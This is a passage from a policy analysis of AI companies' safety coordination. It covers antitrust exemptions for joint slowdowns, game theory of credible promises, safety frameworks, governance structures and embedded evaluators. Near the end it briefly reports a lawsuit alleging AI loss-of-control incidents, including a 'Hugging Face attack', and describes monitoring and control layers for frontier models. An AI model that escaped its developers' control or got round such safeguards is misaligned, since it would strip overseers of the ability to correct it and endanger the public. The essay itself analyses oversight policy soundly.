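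Felstead's other main idea is an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity act. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would go further. Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced it on July 23. It would let companies share information and help one another with six kinds of risk, including weapons, loss of human control, self-improving AI, and theft or copying by countries such as China. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI.

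Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing what risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. They wouldn't need its approval, but the attorney general could ask a judge to stop them by showing that the delay would probably increase the risks overall.

| Proposal | Threats and incidents | Joint testing | Common standards | Conditions for release | Limits on pace |
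|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felstead | Exempt | Rule of reason or a safe harbor | Rule of reason or a safe harbor | Rule of reason, if a specific danger triggers the pause | Rule of reason, if temporary and tied to a specific danger |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Safe harbor | Safe harbor | Probably a safe harbor | Not covered if they simply restrict output | Not covered |
| ICLE | Safe harbor for cyber threats | Safe harbor below 25 percent of the market | Unclear for AI | Not covered | Not covered |
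| ITIF | Safe harbor mainly for old, combined data | Safe harbor if enough rivals remain | Not specific to AI | Not covered | Not covered |
| Schiff and Banks bill | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt, but not boycotts | Exempt after notice | Exempt after notice |

Just Security gives two examples of delays the bill might allow. Companies might want to limit a new model to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese developers couldn't copy its abilities. But if several companies are about to release similar models, those developers need access to only one of them, so one company's caution achieves little. Companies might also want to give the government longer to examine a model before release than the 30 days a recent executive order suggests, but a company that did so alone would fall behind.

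The exemption might not reassure lawyers as much as its supporters hope. It would be an affirmative defence, so companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their conduct had another purpose. Plaintiffs would surely point to the billions a company could save by training new models less often.

The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret. This makes sense because a notice might describe a dangerous flaw that nobody has fixed. But customers and smaller competitors would have no official way to find out what the leading companies had agreed. A public summary without the technical details would make a disguised cartel easier to detect.

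An American exemption wouldn't protect anyone from European competition law either.

### What antitrust officials say

Officials from both parties have been sceptical about an exemption. Giving his personal opinion three days after Amodei's essay, Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that the regulations would keep new competitors out. He also wants new collaboration guidelines, so he seems to object more to immunity than to clearer rules.

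Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books", including those on dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the antitrust division under President Biden, said AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. In his view, genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Woodward also thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

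Kanter's answer is convincing for warnings and joint tests. If officials are confident that these are legal, they would lose little by saying so in writing. But his answer doesn't help a lawyer who has to decide whether a six-week joint delay is genuine collaboration or an illegal limit on output. Officials mostly seem to want to keep the power to sue in such cases.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow down should get special protection. The most common answer was that companies don't need an exemption but that guidance would be useful. The Chamber chose the experts, published their answers without names and gave no count, so the answers are not a representative survey of professional opinion.

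Some of the experts distrusted Congress more than they distrusted the companies. One argued that officials can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a statute. That expert also thought the engineers' case might bar judges from weighing safety against competition. If so, guidance can't solve the legal problem with pacing, because an agency can promise not to sue but can't overrule the Supreme Court. Another expert preferred regulating frontier AI in advance to letting companies coordinate.

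### How much the law has held companies back

The best way to isolate the effect of antitrust law is to look for cooperation that the companies want for commercial reasons. If they hold back even then, fear of the law is a plausible explanation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have a commercial reason for their cooperation against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. All three lose when a Chinese company does this to them.

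When the three began exchanging information to detect such copying, they were unsure what they could legally share, according to ICLE's account of Bloomberg's April report. They exchanged it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Its director, Chris Meserole, later testified that distillation had helped cut America's lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Yet he said antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify copying, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

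This is the strongest evidence that legal fear deters cooperation, because the companies' commercial interests favoured doing more. But Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption, so he has a reason to emphasise the obstacle. The law also narrowed the companies' cooperation without preventing it. When Semafor asked the Justice Department's Omeed Assefi about the arrangement, he declined to comment on it but said he was open to "creative solutions".

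Companies sometimes go ahead despite a legal risk. In April, Anthropic gave Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and others early access to its Mythos model so they could find flaws in their own software. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes a warning that this coalition might violate the Sherman Act. But the partners weren't agreeing to delay any releases, so the coalition is weak evidence of how companies would treat a pause.

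The evidence about other safety work is less clear. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2023. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of collaboration. They may be right, but executives who don't want to help a competitor could also use legal caution as an excuse. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that legal fear may have limited OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests to models that were already public, though the wish to protect trade secrets would explain that equally well.

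OpenAI's conduct suggests that the law leaves companies a good deal of room to cooperate on safety. Amodei asked for a waiver, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for one in the safety talks OpenAI was already holding with Anthropic and Google. Business Today reports that the three companies were also working on an industry standards body, and that Altman had told employees the effort shouldn't depend on the US government to lead it. The antitrust lawyer Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests.

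Lehane compared the talks to the way airlines help one another with safety. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows the legal limits on cooperation. Airlines can share information about accidents, but they were sued over their talk of "capacity discipline." Lehane didn't claim that AI companies could agree on a slower pace without a waiver.

The companies have also been slow to seek reassurance. When Woodward offered to meet them in September, he said none had asked, though they had complained about legal uncertainty for years and the Justice Department had been inviting requests for review letters since July. Requesting a letter might be risky, but a meeting commits a company to very little. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators, according to Law360, but they asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The legal obstacle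 is most real for that kind of coordination.

A company can publish a report on an accident without making an agreement with anyone, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for hiding one. A private channel between companies is still useful for sharing flaws that attackers could exploit, and official guidance would probably be enough to reassure their lawyers about using it. But if a company keeps quiet even when publication would be safe, the reason is more likely to be embarrassment or commercial secrecy than fear of violating the Sherman Act.

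To agree on a limit on the pace of development, the companies would probably need a statutory exemption, because guidance would leave them exposed to private lawsuits. An exemption would also let them sign a contract with penalties that a court would enforce, which guidance can't reliably do. But it wouldn't require any company to sign, so Meta could still refuse.

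## What makes a company's safety promise believable

An agreement to slow down might break antitrust law, so no developer can count on a court to enforce one against a rival. Companies can still make promises, and have made several since September, but a rival deciding whether to slow down has to judge how far to believe them. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in the context of wage talks and military threats.

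### Giving up the freedom to change your mind

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer and a seller who both know that a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him, because at $17,000 the buyer would still be $3,000 better off than if he walked away. But if the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, buying at $17,000 would leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, so he really would refuse.

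The bet works because the buyer gives up a freedom he would have been tempted to use. The seller must know about the bet for it to work. The seller could also pay the third party a small sum to cancel it, so the bet holds only if the third party refuses such offers.

A company that promises to be careful is trying to reassure someone, and Schelling thought such promises often depend on the legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders couldn't make it repay them. Banks can sue AI companies that don't repay their loans, but AI companies mostly can't sue one another for breaking promises about the pace of development.

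People also need a way to see whether the other side has kept its word. If a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", nobody can measure whether it has. Schelling proposed basing the agreement on something visible, even if it isn't quite what the parties care about. Employers do this when they pay salespeople for sales instead of effort. Likewise, a promise not to start an AI training run before a certain date is much easier to check than a promise to develop AI cautiously.

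### Signals that only a careful company can afford

Some companies might keep a safety promise even if nothing forced them to, but they have trouble proving it because a careless company can make the same promise.

Job applicants have the same problem, and *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how education could solve it even if they learned nothing from it. In Spence's example, some workers produce output worth 2 and others produce output worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart before hiring. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who gets the education ends up with 1.25 instead of 1, while a less productive one would end up with 0.5 instead of 1. Only the more productive workers get it, so the employers' rule correctly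 matches pay to output. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also separate the two groups. If education cost everyone the same, employers could learn nothing from it, because everyone would make the same choice.

Admitting outside evaluators could be a similar signal. Any company that lets them in loses some staff time and risks a leak. A careless company also risks that they will report problems it then has to fix. Suppose the total cost is 2 for a careful company and 8 for a careless one. What happens next depends on how much a company gains if others believe it is careful:

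| Value of being believed | Careful company's net gain | Careless company's net gain | Who admits evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −7 | Neither |
| 5 | 3 | −3 | Only the careful company |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | Both |

If rivals initially believe that half of all companies are careful, then at a value of 5 they can be certain that any company that admits evaluators is careful. At a value of 10, they are still only 50 percent sure. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company needs to be 75 percent sure that its rival will pace. If careful companies pace and careless ones race, admitting evaluators is therefore enough to stop the race at a value of 5 but not at 10.

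So a signal can fail just when a company has especially much to gain from being believed, such as when it is about to sell shares or hopes to avoid stricter rules. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on November 19, the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Giving evaluators more access could restore the signal, provided this hurts the careless company more. If the losses from admitting evaluators rose to 3 for the careful company and 14 for the careless one, the careless company would again refuse them, because it would gain only 10. Restricting access weakens the signal. A company that can choose which employees the evaluators talk to, as OpenAI largely can, would lose little by admitting them even if it had something to hide.

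The example leaves out what the evaluators find. Even if every company admits evaluators, their reports may show which companies are careful, so whether they are free to publish matters more than whether a company admits them.

Spence was writing about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. But AI companies deal with the same rivals and recruits year after year, so a good reputation can partly replace a costly signal.

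### Costs paid now and costs paid later

A government can make a promise more believable by spending something now or by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called the first sinking costs and the second tying hands. A government that mobilises troops has sunk a cost, because it can't recover the money whatever it does next. A leader who makes a public threat has tied their hands if voters would punish them for backing down. Martin (2010) noted in *International Institutions* that writers on international relations had often confused the two ideas.

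Money a company has already spent on safety, a sunk cost, may show what it cares about, but doesn't change what it will want to do later. A company can change that by tying its hands, which means arranging to be penalized if it breaks its promise. It loses nothing as long as it keeps its word. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs.

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is a sunk cost. So is OpenAI's September pause, which OpenAI says hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Such a delay hurts a company that cares about security less than a careless one, because the company that cares gets something back for it. To that extent, the delay meets Spence's condition. But a company that was behind schedule or short of chips would also lose little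 by delaying, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. UA.News reports that smaller research projects at Anthropic have continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Once the delay ends, Anthropic will have the same reasons to race as before.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replied that the company makes sacrifices to do the right thing on some occasions but not others, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. A rival would want to know which sacrifices were voluntary before drawing conclusions from them.

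### Why a sincere promise may not last

A company can mean a promise when it makes it and still have good reason to break it later. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that fails a safety test, and breaking the promise would do 5 units of harm to the company through lost reputation. While the company leads by nine months, a three-month delay would do only 2 units of harm, so it keeps its word. Once a rival has drawn level, the same delay would do 9 units of harm, so the company breaks the promise, even though it was sincere when it made it. A rival that can work this out will expect the promise to fail when the race is closest, which is when it would matter most.

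News about a rival can quickly change a company's plans. When OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman told employees to fast-track a competing product, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*.

Investors can apply pressure more formally. OpenAI's 2023 mission statement said it would build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had capped Microsoft's profits at 100 times the original investment. In late 2024, other investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company without such caps (Mint, *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*). OpenAI reached an agreement to convert in October 2025. Its tax filing for 2024, released the following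 month, no longer included "safely" in the mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) counts the changes in wording.

The investors followed Schelling's advice by writing their condition into a contract, so failing to meet it would cost OpenAI money. OpenAI's founders had instead put theirs into a statement that OpenAI could edit. A stock market listing adds to the pressure to make money for shareholders, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* pointed out before either company had gone public.

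### Safety frameworks

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Each company writes its own framework and can change it later. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York now require publication.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its listing. A company that finds its framework inconvenient can avoid the fine by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

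SB 53 gives companies a reason to put as little as possible into the framework that the state can enforce. Anthropic keeps a separate voluntary framework alongside the one for SB 53. This fits the incentive, though a company might also separate the two so that it can promise more in the voluntary one.

A framework's main strength is that changes to it are public. Schelling called a company's reputation a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one, but reputation works this way only if others can see both the original promise and what happened to it. Employees, journalists and rivals can compare two versions of a framework, which they can't do with an assurance an executive gave in private.

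### Promises to the public

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and states have similar laws, so breaking a voluntary promise can be expensive. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted an order about its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

An AI company that advertised independent evaluators and then denied them access to its models might face a similar case. Competitors can also sue over false advertising that costs them sales, so a rival could enforce some of these claims.

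Consumer law protects people who relied on a promise when they decided what to buy. Businesses may well choose an agent because outsiders have tested it, but few people would subscribe to Claude because Anthropic had promised to train its next model later. The subscribers in the class action complain about slower progress, not about broken promises to slow down. A promise to limit the pace of development would therefore be hard to enforce through consumer law. Regulators also usually can't stop a company from openly changing its plans.

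The law also treats vague claims more leniently than specific ones. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer "We take safety seriously", which nobody can prove false, to "evaluators can read all our internal messages", which is easy to check. But the vague claim gives rivals almost no assurance.

### OpenAI's pledge to help a competitor

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusually demanding pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence. The charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and leaves the details to separate agreements.

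The pledge would make slowing down safer for a rival that believed it, but it has almost every weakness that Schelling warned about. The charter doesn't say who decides whether a project is safety-conscious. Two reasonable people could put a project's chance of success at 40 and 60 percent, and only the second would think that OpenAI had to stop. Rivals have no contract that would let them sue if OpenAI broke the pledge. OpenAI would also have to stop just when the prize seemed closest, so it would sacrifice more by keeping the pledge than at any earlier time.

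OpenAI's newer statement of principles, from April 2026, doesn't mention stepping aside for a competitor, according to Euronews (2026). It acknowledges that the company is a much larger force in the world than it used to be. A competitor would therefore be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

### Who controls the company

A company can also try to protect its promises by choosing who has the power to break them. Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect a majority of its board, and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The company's October 26 filing to go public also disclosed a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company they own. Fortune reported that each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and that they can do so without losing this vote.

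These arrangements address the pressure from investors. A shareholder who wanted Anthropic to cancel a safety delay couldn't outvote the founders or choose most of the directors. Breaking a promise for financial gain would therefore require the cooperation of people who were supposed to care about something other than the share price.

These arrangements do much less about pressure from rivals. Unlike Schelling's buyer, Anthropic's founders have kept their freedom to choose. If they decide that OpenAI is too close behind for a delay, the special share helps them race despite other shareholders' objections, just as it would help them slow down. The trustees could replace directors who went along with this, but nothing disclosed about the trust obliges the trustees to enforce a particular limit, so a rival relying on this structure is mostly relying on the founders' and trustees' judgment.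 The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment could change it. The founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

OpenAI's structure gives more power to an outsider, California's attorney general. Under an agreement that OpenAI signed with him in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation controls the business and owns about a quarter of it. The agreement requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make safety and security decisions. The attorney general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement. Rob Bonta, the attorney general who negotiated it, predicted that "safety will be prioritized".

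The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* objects that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, so largely the same people must pursue the mission and raise the company's value. The agreement required the foundation to add one more director who didn't sit on both boards, and the foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The attorney general would also struggle to prove that a decision to train a model quickly went against a mission as broad as benefiting humanity. His power to sue is more useful against breaches of the rules about boards and procedures.

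Both companies are public benefit corporations, which must consider interests besides those of shareholders. Their boards decide how to weigh those interests, as Mint explains. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that decision. Owning $2 million worth of shares in a listed company is enough, so a charity could buy the right to sue. But judges rarely overrule directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

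### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company that promises to slow down alone may find the promise too expensive to keep. A promise to slow down if others do is safer. Anthropic has made one, which Felstead quoted in Lawfare and described as a statement that the company was prepared to halt development of its most lucrative products if competitors verifiably did the same.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which its research institute published before the Hugging Face attack, is guarded about pausing. It says that, given systems that let developers check one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. The essay says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but it doesn't specify any of these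 for Anthropic's own offer.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. Nobody outside the company can know whether he is right. Anthropic gives up nothing until the conditions for a pause are met, so a company with no intention of pausing could make the same offer just as easily. Amodei's second essay contains a related promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Rivals can't observe that condition at all, because it is a belief inside the company.

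Conditional promises can still start coordination if at least one of them is binding. Suppose companies A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma where each gets 8 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. A promises to slow down if B does. If nothing binds A, B expects A to race anyway, so B races too and both get 4. But if A would lose 3 by breaking its promise, racing after B slows down would earn A only 7, which is less than the 8 from slowing down. B can therefore slow down first and expect 8 instead of 4. One binding promise is enough here because A sees what B has done before it acts. Schelling showed that if the two have to move at the same time, both must bind themselves.

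### How conditional promises stall

If two companies each promise to slow down once the other does, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. In July, signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* and Altman each stated a reason to wait for others. The signatories acknowledged that no company could risk easing off alone, and Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

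One company has to take a step that doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Amodei did this in September by committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same within hours. Evaluators are a convenient place to start because a company that admits them alone loses little of its lead. They may also make later conditional promises easier to check, which is why Amodei called them the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

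A company gives up more by being the first to limit its pace, but companies could divide the limit into smaller steps. Schelling described two people who would each give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other did. Whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they take turns paying $10,000, neither risks more than one payment at a time, and each payment gives the other person a reason to continue. AI companies could begin with a week's delay each and lengthen it as the evaluators confirmed that everyone had complied. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on its successors could be a first step. The method works less well if a single week's head start could decide the race.

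Larger groups make stalling more likely. Suppose each of four rivals has an 80 percent chance of joining, independently of the others. A promise that takes effect only if all four join has a 41 percent chance of doing so. If any three are enough, the chance rises to 82 percent, but the companies that join must accept that one rival might not. A company that waits for every developer needed for a meaningful pause may wait indefinitely. Anthropic's essay says such a pause would need developers in several countries, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part.

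An undefined word such as "verifiable" can cause the same paralysis. Suppose A thinks a slowdown is verifiable if evaluators have inspected its largest training run, while B wants proof that A has no other runs. A slows down, but B keeps going and says A hasn't met the condition. A can't tell from the wording of the promise whether B is sincere or making an excuse. Anthropic's essay distinguishes verifying a pause from detecting a violation, which it calls a lower standard, and says even detection is much harder for AI than for missile silos.

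A more useful promise would name the rivals it depends on and say what will be measured, who will check it and by when. For example, Anthropic might promise not to start a new pretraining run before June if METR certified by March that OpenAI and Google hadn't started one either. Everyone could tell whether the condition had been met, and if it had, Anthropic would be embarrassed to go ahead. But such a promise would be far better evidence of an illegal agreement than the September posts behind the class action. Until Congress or the courts settle what rivals may agree on, companies have a legal reason to keep their conditional promises vague, which makes them harder to rely on.

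## How voluntary safety promises have held up

AI companies have been making safety promises to governments since July 2023. They have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice. When keeping a promise might have let rivals get ahead, they tended to rewrite it.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Nine more had signed by July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming (attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour), sharing information about risks, reporting on their models' abilities and limits, and protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy.

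*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately made all 480 judgments and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

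The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed last, scored 13.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps promote their products. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but that is impossible if only five companies scored above zero and none scored above two thirds.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had red-teamed for every danger named in the commitments.

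A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the high scores are also too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking, partly because half of them don't make image or audio models, so they passed automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

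The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The original seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better. The White House set up no way to monitor the companies, so nobody recorded what each company was doing before it signed.

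### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and say in it what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that had published frameworks by late 2025. Ten were among the original 16 signatories. The six signatories missing from the list include IBM, Mistral and Samsung. Some frameworks also came late. xAI had only a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and published it after about six.

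Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would still have reached only 52 percent. The criteria were stricter than anything the companies had signed, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke its promise. But the researchers also found that companies generally didn't specify the level of capability at which they would pause development. Without that threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept the most important part of its Seoul promise.

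The companies had also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and no one had the authority to decide who was right.

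### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now contain terms that let the company do less if its competitors do less.

| Framework | What rivals have to do | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "adjust our requirements" |
| Google, April 2026 | Offer similarly capable models with few safeguards | Treat the added risk of its own release as "likely low" |
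| Anthropic, July 2026 | Come close enough that Anthropic no longer has a significant lead | End a delay that it began for safety |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. Before relaxing anything, it would confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions have some value, particularly the announcement, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. The same revision ended mandatory testing for whether a model could spread disinformation.

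Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on the idea of marginal risk. If a terrorist can already get help from somebody else's unprotected model, a second unprotected model adds little danger. That is reasonable for one company considering one release, but it works badly as a rule for a whole industry, because the first careless release gives every other company an excuse to argue that its own safeguards matter less. If each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of making such a release in a given year, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them will.

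Google acknowledges in its framework that some protections would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Although some revisions have loosened the rules, in April 2026 Google added a set of lower capability thresholds so that some precautions start earlier.

Anthropic changed its commitments the most. Its earlier policy promised adequate safeguards before it trained or released a model, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

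The current version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits Anthropic to delay development if necessary in two cases, both involving models that could replace the company's whole research staff or that come with a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

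Neither commitment applies to a close race against even one careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to. So the policy binds the company only when a delay would do fairly little harm to its competitive position. This may soon matter, because METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is very close to the policy's threshold of two.

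Opinions differ on whether Anthropic broke its word. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any existing protection, and that it added risk reports and a public list of safety goals. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did break its commitments. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it published the change. But according to Semafor, a member of its board wrote that the new system replaced "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a metaphor for binding yourself to a commitment because you expect to want to break it later.

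An earlier revision also came at a convenient time. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. Its stated reason, which may be true, was that the dangers in question didn't depend much on an employee stealing the weights.

Anthropic has done better on goals that don't slow it down. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it planned to build, by January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards better than all its bug bounty participants combined. It finished in October 2026.

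### The White House Accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI). The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but didn't sign.

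Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
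3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord carries no penalties and creates no new legal duties. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they left open the possibility that governments might later make these measures law. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

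The accord is a partial improvement by the standards Wang and colleagues drew from the 2023 commitments. They recommended that commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them and allow the public to check them. The accord concentrates on frontier developers and calls for an outside check on the controls as a whole, which the 2023 commitments didn't. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the reports go to a committee of its board.

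### The first embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited the accord when they announced evaluators, but Amodei and Altman had already promised to bring in evaluators on September 12. Before the early October dispute over publication rights, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence, according to The Indian Express.

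Anthropic largely kept its promise in its agreement with METR. Its arrangement with Accenture, its first evaluator, raises more doubts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, so the arrangement isn't simply the $1 billion payment to Accenture that The American Conservative reported. However, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, says an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it examines. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition because it has a large business helping customers adopt Claude.

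OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. Apollo Research's conversations with employees are limited, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote acknowledging that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce, another of the four assessors, can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of the work by Goodfire, the fourth assessor. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The accord calls only for an independent evaluator, so OpenAI may well be meeting its terms while falling short of Altman's pledge.

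Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

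It is hard to say how much of this progress was voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### What it cost OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down alone

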